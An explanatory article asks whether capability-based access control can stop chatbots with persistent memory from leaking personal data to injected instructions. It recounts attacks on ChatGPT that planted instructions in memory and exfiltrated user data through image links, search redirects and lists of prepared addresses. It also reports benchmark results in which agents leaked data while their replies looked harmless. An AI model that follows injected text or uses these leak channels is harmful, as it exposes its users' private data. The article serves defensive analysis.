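# Can capability-based access control stop a chatbot with memory from leaking personal data to injected instructions?

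## What a confused deputy is, and why a chatbot with memory resembles one

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority tricked it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records at the prompting of a user who had no right to change them. Hardy argued that capabilities would have prevented the loss. A capability, in this sense, is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it.

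Security researchers now apply Hardy's term to chatbots. Many assistants built on large language models have persistent memory, which means they store text about the user and reuse it in later conversations. Many can also read mail, send mail and fetch web pages with permission the user gave once. Such an assistant holds private data and has several ways to send it out, and a stranger can influence it by writing something it will read. Whether Hardy's solution works here depends partly on how closely the assistant resembles the compiler.

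### The compiler and the billing file

The events took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The compiler was stored in a system directory, SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.

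The billing records, in a file called BILL, were in SYSX too. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found the compiler's licence and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to want output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but its developers wrote the code before SYSX had a name, and some people had legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse BILL, but then someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until the staff granted the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the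 compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler ran with the permissions of the user who started it, and the licence added Tymshare's. In Hardy's words, it "serves two masters". The licence was meant for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output, but the compiler could not tell the operating system which of the two a given request relied on. If it could have, the request to open BILL would have failed, because the user had no right to that file.

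A narrower licence would have solved only part of the problem. If the staff had let the compiler write only to STAT, BILL would have been safe, but, as Hardy notes, a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) tells a simplified version in which the compiler has good reason to write to BILL because it stores billing information there. The paper identifies the same fault, that the compiler uses its legitimate authority for the wrong purpose.

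### Authority, designation, access lists and capabilities

Miller and colleagues define authority as the ability to access a resource. Authority is ambient when it applies to whatever a program does, without the program specifying which permission it is using or for whom. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open only for approved people. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. The home files license was also ambient.

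Designation means specifying which resource an action will affect, for example by a file name, an address or a reference. Anyone at Tymshare could designate BILL by typing its name, but doing so gave them no right to the file. Hardy thought it a sign of poor design that one mechanism specified which file the compiler should write and a separate one determined whether it was allowed to.

An access list is attached to a resource and records who may do what with it. BILL's list might let the billing program write and the auditors read. The list identifies accounts or people, so a program that needs the resource must identify it some other way, usually by name. Access lists therefore always separate designation from authority, and Miller and colleagues see this separation as a persistent source of confused deputies.

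A capability combines a reference to a resource with the right to use it, so a program cannot present one without the other. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) states the consequence: "No authority comes from who you are." seL4 is an operating-system kernel that keeps capabilities in memory no program can map, so no program can forge one. Hardy's remedy at Tymshare would have been to build one capability for STAT into the compiler and have the user supply another for the debugging output.

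### Text that a model takes for an instruction

A language model receives a single stretch of text, its context, and continues it. The software around the model assembles the context from the developer's instructions, the user's request, stored memories and any emails or documents the task requires. The model's output can include tool calls, which are structured requests that the software carries out, such as sending a message or opening a web address.

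Nothing in a language model enforces a boundary between the instructions in its context and the material it is meant to work on. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix the cause of SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may comply.

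This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that a model reads while working for its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. In their account, the attacker needs no direct access to the assistant, only a way to put text where the assistant is likely to retrieve it. One threat they listed was an attack on a personal assistant that reads mail, looks up personal data and sends mail accordingly. They also noted that an injection could persist across sessions by causing the assistant to copy it into memory.

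### How an assistant remembers

The software around the model stores text and supplies it again later; the model itself does not learn about the user as it talks. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the software extracts what seems important from a conversation, stores it as entries, and retrieves the relevant ones when the model needs more context. Systems differ in what they store and how they choose what to retrieve. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built a simulated email assistant and ran it with each of the main memory designs.

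The simplest design is a saved list. The model has a tool for adding entries, which it is supposed to use when the user asks it to remember something, and the software puts the whole list into the context at every turn. A second design stores passages. The software cuts past conversations into chunks (512 characters each in the test by Das and colleagues), indexes them by meaning, and retrieves the eight that best match the user's current message. A third design stores extracted facts. A separate model summarizes each turn as short statements, merges them with those already stored, and removes duplicates. The ten most relevant facts are added to the context with each new message. The same tests included an assistant with no separate store, which kept the conversation history in its context and dropped the oldest part when the context was full.

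Commercial products mix these. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a saved list. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that writes memories from past chats, and released a much-expanded version in June 2026. Besides what the user types, memories can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

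In all of these designs, text from one session returns to the model's context in later ones, and that text can include a stranger's words. With a saved list, injected text can tell the model to call the memory tool. With passages or extracted facts, the model may not need to call a tool, because the software may store the assistant's replies and the output of its tools, which can contain the stranger's email. Text that first arrived as a document fetched from outside then enters through the system prompt, as Das and colleagues point out. The system prompt holds the developer's own instructions, and models are trained to trust it more than any other part of the context.

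### How far the two cases match

| | Hardy's compiler | Assistant with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model, with the software that carries out its tool calls |
| Two masters | Tymshare, which granted the licence, and the user who ran the compiler | The assistant's user, and whoever wrote the text it reads |
| Resource | The billing file | Stored facts about the user, and the channels that can carry them out |
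| Misused permission | Licence to write anywhere in SYSX | Standing permission to read memory, send mail and open web addresses |

A confused deputy and a chatbot with memory both have ambient permission. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) observes that agents (models that act through tools) often work with credentials that stay valid for a whole session, so an injection has no authorisation check to defeat and only has to redirect an agent that already has permission.

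The row on masters fits less well. Tymshare and the compiler's user each contributed some authority, while the author of a hostile email contributes none. That author can still contribute a designation, such as an address to write to, and this part of the parallel is close because in both cases one party's authority acts on something a different party chose. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the classical deputy, which is unclear about which principal (the party it acts for) it is serving, from an agent, which serves one principal throughout but cannot reliably tell what that principal intended.

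Some authors use Hardy's term more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent holds, as when an employee gets a company chatbot to list everyone's salaries. This definition excludes an assistant that leaks its own user's data. The wider usage, which includes such leaks, is at least as common. It also keeps what mattered in the Tymshare case, that properly held authority was used for someone else's purpose.

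Two differences between Hardy's case and the assistant's matter more than the terminology. First, Hardy's case destroyed a file, which an operator with a backup can restore, while the assistant's discloses data, such as a diagnosis, which nobody can take back once a stranger has received it. Second, the damage at Tymshare came from a single write to the wrong file, so refusing that write would have prevented it. A leak takes both a read and a send, and the user may have good reasons to permit both.

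The compiler also ran fixed code. A hostile user could choose the file name, but the rest of the program ran as written, and no file name could have made it send the bills to a competitor. A language model can take any text as an instruction, so a stranger may influence which tool it calls, what the message contains and who receives it. David C concludes that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable". This conclusion applies to the model itself, so safeguards around it may still help, and David C recommends them.

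### Maya's assistant

Suppose a user, Maya, has told her assistant about a diagnosis and her home address, and the assistant has stored both. The assistant can read and send mail from her account and open web addresses. A clinic emails to ask whether she can come on Thursday instead of Tuesday, and Maya tells the assistant to answer. The right reply is one sentence long and needs neither stored fact. But while doing the task, the assistant reads text written by an attacker, which might be in another email in the inbox, on a page the clinic's email links to, or pasted into the clinic's email itself.

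In an outside-address attack, the injected text tells the assistant to send the stored data to an address Maya never mentioned, such as a mailbox or a web server. If the assistant opens a web address that has the diagnosis written into it, whoever runs the server can read the diagnosis in the request. Any route by which data can leave the assistant is an outbound channel. Web searches are an easy one to overlook, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details when it words them. Of the attacks on Maya, this one is nearest to Hardy's story, because the attacker chooses the destination and the assistant uses Maya's standing permission to send the data there.

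In a permitted-recipient attack, the injected text makes the assistant add the diagnosis to the reply it is already writing to the clinic, without changing the recipient. Maya asked for that message and chose who would receive it, so only the contents are wrong. The attacker benefits if they can read the clinic's front-desk mailbox or are someone Maya writes to, but Maya loses control of who learns the diagnosis whether or not the attacker benefits. This attack has no counterpart at Tymshare, where the output went to a file that the user had no right to write to.

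A planted-memory attack takes two conversations. During the exchange with the clinic, the assistant saves the injected text to its memory and sends the reply as it should. Weeks later, Maya asks for help with a tax return. The saved text comes back into the context, and the assistant leaks personal data to an outside address or a permitted recipient. By then, she may have deleted the email that started the attack. Das and colleagues name three preconditions: a memory that is filled automatically from conversations, a tool that reads untrusted content, and a tool that transmits data. Maya's assistant meets all three, as does almost any assistant useful for handling mail.

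### Four meanings of "capability"

Several recent proposals would protect an assistant like Maya's with "capabilities", but they use the word in different senses. Miller and colleagues were already complaining in 2003 that authors had used the term for several security models, and that people then blamed capabilities for weaknesses that only some of those models had.

For Hardy, a capability is a reference. If the only one Maya's assistant held was for sending mail to the clinic, it could not write to anyone else. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the word to mean a signed token, issued after a policy check, that permits a specific action on a specific resource for a short time. The token in their banking example lasts thirty seconds and covers one transfer. It does not identify the payee, whose name still arrives as ordinary text and has to pass a separate check.

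In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, a capability is a label on a piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the label records where a value came from and who may read it, and that the system checks the label before each tool call. Maya's diagnosis could carry a label that names her as its only reader. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) contrasts this with its own system, TACIT, which attaches capabilities to code rather than data. Before a program runs, TACIT checks which capabilities its code retains.

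In its weakest sense, "capability" means only that a tool is on the list of those the model may call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls control over that list "capability gating" and objects that it doesn't determine whether a particular call, with particular values, is allowed. An assistant that has to answer mail needs the send tool on its list, so capability gating would stop none of the attacks on Maya. Machine-learning researchers also use "capability" for anything a model is able to do, a sense unrelated to permissions. It is best to use the word alone only for Hardy's reference and to give the other senses fuller names.

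| Name | What it is | Who uses "capability" this way |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it | Hardy; Miller and colleagues; *Taming AI Agents with seL4* |
| Capability token | A signed, short-lived permit for a stated action | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
| Capability label | A record, attached to a value, of its sources and permitted readers | CaMeL, as described in *CaMeLoT* |
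| Tool exposure | The presence of a tool on the model's list | The frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic criticises |

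## How personal data has been drawn out of assistants with memory, and how far training and patches help

The outside-address and planted-memory attacks on Maya have both worked against ChatGPT, in several demonstrations by researchers since 2024. OpenAI closed many of the routes the researchers used. In these cases, data often left the assistant through features that people don't usually think of as sending anything.

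### Images and fixed links, 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after its release by bringing outside text into a chat through documents, images and web pages. In *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post on the blog Embrace The Red, he reported that a Google document mentioned in a conversation could make ChatGPT save memories, one for each bullet point. An uploaded image could do the same, and a short instruction could erase every memory the user had. Web pages were harder to use because ChatGPT read them but at first would not call the memory tool. Rehberger got past this a few times by having the page ask for a picture first and a memory second. The user's only warning was a small "Memory updated" notice above the reply. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than treating it as a security vulnerability.

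A planted memory can't leak data without a way to send it out. Rehberger showed one in September 2024, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page or document got ChatGPT to save an instruction to include an image, which could be invisible, in every later reply, with the user's words written into the image's address. An app has to request an image from the server that hosts it, so the attacker's server received each new conversation as it happened.

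According to Rehberger's timeline, OpenAI had known about the image channel since April 2023. In December 2023 it added url_safe, a check on whether an address is safe to display. The check ran inside the app, and at first only the web version had it, so the iPhone app stayed exposed and new apps for macOS and Android launched with the same vulnerability. In September 2024 OpenAI fixed the macOS app by blocking the image request, but a website could still write to memory.

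ChatGPT also had a rule that it could open a web address only if that exact address appeared in the prompt, which was meant to stop it from writing personal data into one. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, got around the rule by supplying a list of complete addresses, one for each age bracket, and telling ChatGPT to open the one that fitted the user. The address it opened revealed the user's age bracket. A choice among *n* addresses can carry up to log₂ *n* bits, so two addresses are enough to learn whether Maya has a particular diagnosis.

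Schwartzman pointed out that memory makes this worse. One injection can tell ChatGPT to start noting a fact about the user, and a second, perhaps a month later, can collect it. Schwartzman reported the problem through Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's vulnerability reports, and was told it was not applicable.

### Search redirects and a mailbox, 2025

By 2025 OpenAI had further separated web pages from the user's memories. The security company Tenable found that when ChatGPT opens a page, it passes the job to a second model, SearchGPT, which cannot see the memories. An injection on the page therefore reaches a model with no personal data to leak. The attack in Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) needed several steps to get around this separation.

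Tenable placed the injected text in the comments under a blog post and on a website about an obscure topic that showed the text only to OpenAI's browsing system. A user could reach the second site just by asking ChatGPT a question. The browsing model followed the injected text and ended its summary with a further instruction. ChatGPT read the summary as part of its own conversation and carried out the instruction when the user next wrote. The user did not see this instruction because a bug in the ChatGPT website hid most of the opening line of a code block.

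The data left through links on bing.com, which the url_safe check always passed. Bing's search results are links on that domain that redirect to the real site. Nobody can edit those links to add data, so Tenable got Bing to index one page for each letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT spell out information from its memory of the user by displaying images through the matching links. The browsing model could also get ChatGPT to save the instruction to memory, so that the leak recurred in every later conversation. Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. OpenAI had patched some but not all of the findings when Tenable published, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*.

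Another security company, Radware, attacked ChatGPT through the user's mailbox. In Radware's *ZombieAgent* (January 2026), the attacker sends an email and waits for the user to ask ChatGPT for any task involving Gmail. ChatGPT finds the instructions in the inbox and opens web addresses that carry the data out. OpenAI's servers fetch those pages, so the data has left before the user sees a reply. By then ChatGPT would not alter any address it was given, so Radware used Schwartzman's method on a larger scale, with one ready-made address for each letter and digit. To keep the characters in order, Radware needed a separate set of addresses for each position, or 360 addresses for a ten-character string.

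OpenAI had two further rules to protect memory. A chat that used a connector, meaning a link to an outside account such as Gmail, could not also use memory, and ChatGPT could not open an attacker's web address that came from memory. Radware found that the first rule worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. The attack therefore used a shared file to plant two instructions in memory. One was to read a particular email from the attacker before every answer and follow the instructions in it, and the other was to save anything sensitive the user mentioned. The second rule did not apply because the attacker's addresses came from the email rather than from memory.

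In another variant, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server mailed the same attack to each of them. Radware also showed that an attacker could change a stored medical history so that ChatGPT would give harmful advice. Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, 81 days later. Radware gives no details of the fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped all leaks through ChatGPT's choice of links or only this particular method.

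None of these leaks used a tool meant for sending messages. ChatGPT leaked the data by displaying images, following search redirects and opening pages, so withholding permission to send mail would not have protected the user. In Schwartzman's and Radware's attacks, ChatGPT also complied with the link rule. The rule restricted what an address could contain, but ChatGPT leaked the data through its choice of which address to open.

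### Leaks that leave no trace in the reply

Maya is unlikely to notice such a leak by reading her assistant's replies. *Silent Egress*, a paper by eBay researchers, recorded network traffic to find out how often the reply would have revealed an attack. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and could make web requests. The researchers put a secret key in its context and asked it to summarize a page with an injection in its title, description, body or link text. An automatic link preview can pass some of these parts to a model even if the user never asked about the page.

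Across 16 versions of the attack, each run 30 times, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the final reply looked harmless. The agent never contacted that server in 120 runs with ordinary pages. Half of the versions included instructions to send the secret in four pieces, which defeats a filter that looks for the whole secret in one request. The agent contacted the server in 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when the secret went in one piece.

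The researchers then tried several defences against a version of the attack that had succeeded every time, testing each defence 30 times. A system prompt telling the model to treat web content as data cut the success rate to 67%. Tags marking the outside text as untrusted made no difference on their own, but the two together cut it to 57%. A list of permitted web domains, enforced by the software that makes the request, stopped every leak. The attacker's domain in this test was plainly not on the list, though, and the researchers warn that a redirect on a permitted site could get round it, as Tenable's Bing links got round url_safe.

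The set-up favoured the attacker because the secret was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal and the model was weak, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to current assistants. Whether a leak stays hidden depends less on the model, because any agent of this kind produces tool calls and replies as separate outputs.

### Why better models and patches might be enough

Someone who trusts the vendors could still be optimistic despite these attacks. ChatGPT runs largely on OpenAI's servers, so most fixes reach every user at once. The attacks also depended on many steps working together. Tenable needed both a way to pass instructions from the browsing model to ChatGPT and a redirect that url_safe would allow, so OpenAI could stop the leak by blocking either one.

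Training can also help against the permitted-recipient attack, which link rules don't catch because there is no suspicious address. A model that recognizes that the injected text isn't part of Maya's request will leave out the diagnosis, whatever the channel. It can do this without interrupting her for approval or giving up any tools.

Resistance has improved quickly, too. By July 2026 OpenAI's latest models had reached the ceiling of the commonly used tests, so the company built an automated attacker to find weaknesses it could fix through training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes this attacker. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, against attacks of this kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, gives a resistance of 99.79% to indirect injections, averaged over queries to the model, up from 96.23%. That cut failures by a factor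 of about 18. In another test, an agent came across a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none.

OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of rules for when to stop and ask the user, for example before sending certain messages. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) from 14.1% to 8.8%. It did not lower Astra's rate, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

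These results make a leak from Maya's assistant much less likely than it was in 2024, but they vary between models. GPT-6 Sol, from the same family as Astra, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in OpenAI's October tests but only 97.13% of indirect ones, as Cross reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in GPT-5.6. The indirect figure is the relevant one for Maya because her attacker is a stranger writing emails, whereas in a direct attack the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

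Users also can't assume that a new model keeps all the robustness of the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that when OpenAI tested those two models, released in November, it found that resistance to jailbreaks had slipped and adjusted the models' refusals to compensate. A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get forbidden help, so this is not evidence that resistance to injection fell as well.

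### Instructions that come back as memories

OpenAI describes its indirect tests as attacks that use malicious instructions in third-party content. In the second conversation of a planted-memory attack, the instruction instead comes from Maya's stored memories, which the model has more reason to trust.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation in 288 cases. In one, an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a rule, and the researchers delete the note. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent writes a complete one with the wrong recipient. Of the 288 cases, 192 hide the instruction in outside content and 96 put it in the task itself. They cover twelve attacker goals, including sending a copy of a user's records to a destination the attacker chooses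 and adding a recipient to a draft message.

The researchers ran every case three times on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent had saved an instruction from outside content, that instruction changed the later decision in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the combination of system and model. Of 2,304 exposures to outside content, 1,920 left a rule in memory and 1,305 (57% of all exposures) changed the later task. On average, in 56% of the cases where the agent had saved the rule, it followed the attacker's instruction, finished the user's task and did nothing that the grader judged abnormal.

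The rules also lasted across sessions. In a separate test on Claude Code, the researchers ran four unrelated sessions between the exposure and the later task. In cases where the agent had saved the rule at the start, the attacker's success rate fell only from 70% to 60% with GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

Several features of the design push these rates up. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, whereas Maya only asked for a reply to the clinic. The researchers repeated the request once if the agent saved nothing to memory. Both main models date from 2025 and had none of Astra's training. The scoring also counted decisions written into documents, and no data left the test environment. A smaller test used a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and placed the injection in an image on a shopping page. In a later session, the model ranked the weakest option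 first in 40% of runs, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean.

MemHarmBench gives a reason to doubt that models which resist instructions in a fresh email will also resist them once they are in memory, but it does not refute the claim that the best current training would withstand them. A vendor could settle this by publishing separate results for planted memories.

### Attackers who adjust

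A test with fixed attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, while a real attacker can see that an attack failed and change it. Rehberger did this by hand in 2024. When the text behind the image demonstration stopped working in July, he soon replaced it with a new version.

Automated and competitive testing shows the same weakness in later models. OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. But when the testing company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its own competitions against GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated a 27% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The estimate for Astra was much lower, at 8.5%, but the attacks came from competitions between January and April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the competitors could not have tailored them to it.

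SuperAlign, a blog on AI security, reproduces figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that show the attack success rate rising with repeated attempts. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so this rise is more informative than the rates themselves.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
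| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding with a restricted set of tools, safeguards on or off | 200 | 0% |

In the coding setting, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even with the safeguards off. Attacks on the same model succeeded in most cases in another environment, so a single resistance figure for a model can mislead. Maya's assistant reads mail from anyone and opens web pages, which gives an attacker more ways to inject instructions than a restricted coding tool does.

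Google's models seem to fit the pattern as well. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, is the only one known to have recorded successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model withstood the existing tests but failed a new one. PromptArmor is a security company that works in this market, so it has an interest in the result.

### What a low rate means when attempts are cheap

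If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, this chance is 3% after 15 attempts, 19% after 100 and 88% after 1,000. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, it exceeds 50% by the 24th attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as it is for Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Some situations apparently withstand nearly every wording, while others fail early. The formula therefore overstates the risk to well-protected users, and poorly protected users face more risk than the average rate suggests.

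An attacker who doesn't care which users are hit can expect the number of leaks to equal the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a rate of 0.21%, a million emails would produce about 2,100 leaks. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI's figure is per query rather than per person, and its automated attacker may be better or worse than a criminal. But email costs almost nothing to send, and Radware's self-spreading version finds its own recipients.

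An attacker who wants Maya's data in particular can open an account with the same assistant, give it an invented diagnosis, and revise the email until it works. They then send Maya only the version that succeeded. OpenAI may notice the tests and block the account, which makes the attack harder. The email may also fail because Maya's mail and memories differ from those in the attacker's account. Even so, a failure rate measured over all attacks is a poor guide to whether an attack that someone has already tested will fail.

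Rules in the surrounding software give a different kind of assurance from a model's test results. If a model leaked nothing in 30 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The domain list in *Silent Egress* also had 30 clean runs, but the number of runs hardly matters there because the code refuses every address not on the list, however persuasive the injected text is. This assurance covers only what the rule forbids, so Radware could still get the data out even though OpenAI's link rule worked every time.

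## The case for capabilities: the right to act comes with the thing acted on

OpenAI's link rule restricted what a web address could contain, so attackers leaked data through the choice of address instead. Advocates of capabilities expect such failures in any system that grants broad permission and then forbids the dangerous uses, because its designers have to think of those uses before an attacker does. They would instead start a program with no access and let it act only on the things someone hands to it.

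### Why better checks did not satisfy Hardy

Hardy rejected checks on file names because the compiler's developers could not know which names would become sensitive, and because some users had a right to write in SYSX. A name check can also approve a name that leads to a forbidden file, which matters again now that language models write the names. *String processing errors* (2026), a mailing-list thread, discusses a model that may open anything in the directory /data and requests "/data/../etc/passwd". The name starts with the permitted directory, but the two dots mean "go up a level", so the operating system opens the system's file of user accounts.

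Tymshare tried adding a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler state whether it was using its own licence or its user's permissions. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then fail. This came closer to solving the problem than any name check, because it addressed the fault Hardy had identified. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also held permissions that had nothing to do with files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required were scattered through the system. Programmers also had to choose the right authority every time they opened a file.

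Meanwhile the rules for opening files kept growing. A clause that let programs open a new class of files made some safe program unsafe, and a clause that restricted access broke some legitimate program. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

### The compiler with two references

Under Hardy's remedy, the compiler uses a capability from the staff when it writes statistics to STAT and one from the user when it writes debugging output. The compiler needs no file names, and the operating system doesn't check a list of permissions.

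To destroy the billing records, a user would have to pass the compiler a capability to BILL, and users have none. Knowing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer accepts names. STAT is safe for the same reason, and a narrower licence could not have protected it.

Ordinary computers sometimes give a program the right to use a file by passing it the open file. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. With "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the copying program receives two names and must open the files itself, so it has to run with permission to open any file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes the program two open handles. On today's systems cat also runs with all the user's permissions, but for this job it needs only the handles. They say capability systems differ from current ones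 mainly in not supporting the way cp works.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage. But in KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, they replaced so many other mechanisms that the system was usually smaller than an equivalent one with access lists. Hardy was less impressed by systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms, because some of these systems had the drawbacks of both. Adding capabilities to an assistant today carries the same risk, because the mail and storage services behind it still use accounts and access lists.

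### What access lists leave out

Access lists sort permissions by resource and capabilities sort them by program, but Miller and colleagues argue that the two also differ in how programs refer to resources and how permissions change. A table of permissions shows neither, so they call the common belief that the two are equivalent a myth. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different, but they also found that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack.

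Miller and colleagues list seven properties that separate the models. One of them, "no designation without authority", means that anything that designates a resource also carries the right to use it, so an attacker cannot designate a resource it has no right to use.

A system with this property also has no ambient authority, because a program must choose which permission to use by presenting a reference. Removing ambient authority by other means gives less protection. Miller and colleagues imagine a program that holds separate keys but tries each one until the door opens. The program can still use a key for the wrong purpose, so it has to keep track of what each key is for.

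The property with the most practical effect on an assistant is "dynamic subject creation". A subject is anything that can hold permissions. Access lists must name their subjects, and someone must keep the names up to date, so in practice the subjects are long-lived accounts. Capability systems can treat every running copy of a program as a new subject with its own permissions. A designer can then decide what Maya's assistant may do while answering one email, rather than what it may do in general.

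Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires, depends on this property. It also requires separate protection for resources created while the system is running, such as each new entry in Maya's memory. Current assistants fall far short of least privilege. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security company Semgrep, points out that an assistant connected to servers for files, databases, email and a command shell has all of their permissions combined. An injection in an email can therefore reach the shell, even though the email task doesn't need it.

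The guarantee against confused deputies is conditional. In *Confused deputy*, another mailing-list thread, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved such vulnerabilities impossible in a capability system. William ML Leslie replied that a programmer can still create one by keeping a deputy's capabilities in a table and letting the client choose among them. Mark Miller, a co-author of *Capability Myths Demolished* and *Paradigm Regained*, said that a deputy is safe if it designates things only by capability, but called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not meet.

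An assistant built on a language model cannot fully meet it either. The model produces only text, so the software has to keep the references in a table and let the model choose one by its label. Injected text can influence that choice, which makes the assistant Leslie's deputy. The assistant's safety therefore depends on what the table contains, and creating a new subject for each task allows the table to be short.

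### Passing access on and taking it back

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are programs. In a capability system, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice has a reference to Carol to pass on and a reference to Bob to send it through. Miller and Shapiro sum up the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of programs, neither group can create one.

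Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities* (2017) lists the only three ways a program can get a capability: it can create the resource, receive the capability from another program that holds it, or start with it because its creator supplied it. An engineer can therefore work out the most a program could ever reach by following its references outward, without predicting what the program will try to do. This makes the approach appealing as a defence for language models, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

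It also makes confinement possible, meaning that a program can work on private data without being able to pass it to anyone else. Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the owner does not trust. The owner can enter financial data safely because no wires come out of the box. A program that is already running may have connections its user can't see, so the user starts a fresh copy from the code, with only the references they have chosen. Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of a program's actions.

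Miller and colleagues reject the view, long held by some researchers, that capability systems cannot confine anything. Boebert argued in 1984 that a program with low clearance could leave a capability in memory where a program with high clearance can read it. The second program could then use that capability to write secrets down to the lower level. Miller and colleagues answer that this works only if programs can send a capability anywhere they can send data, and most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

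A secret web link that works for anyone who has its text is a capability that an assistant's model could paste into an email. A label such as "reply-1" would be useless to whoever received it, because it has meaning only in the table for one task.

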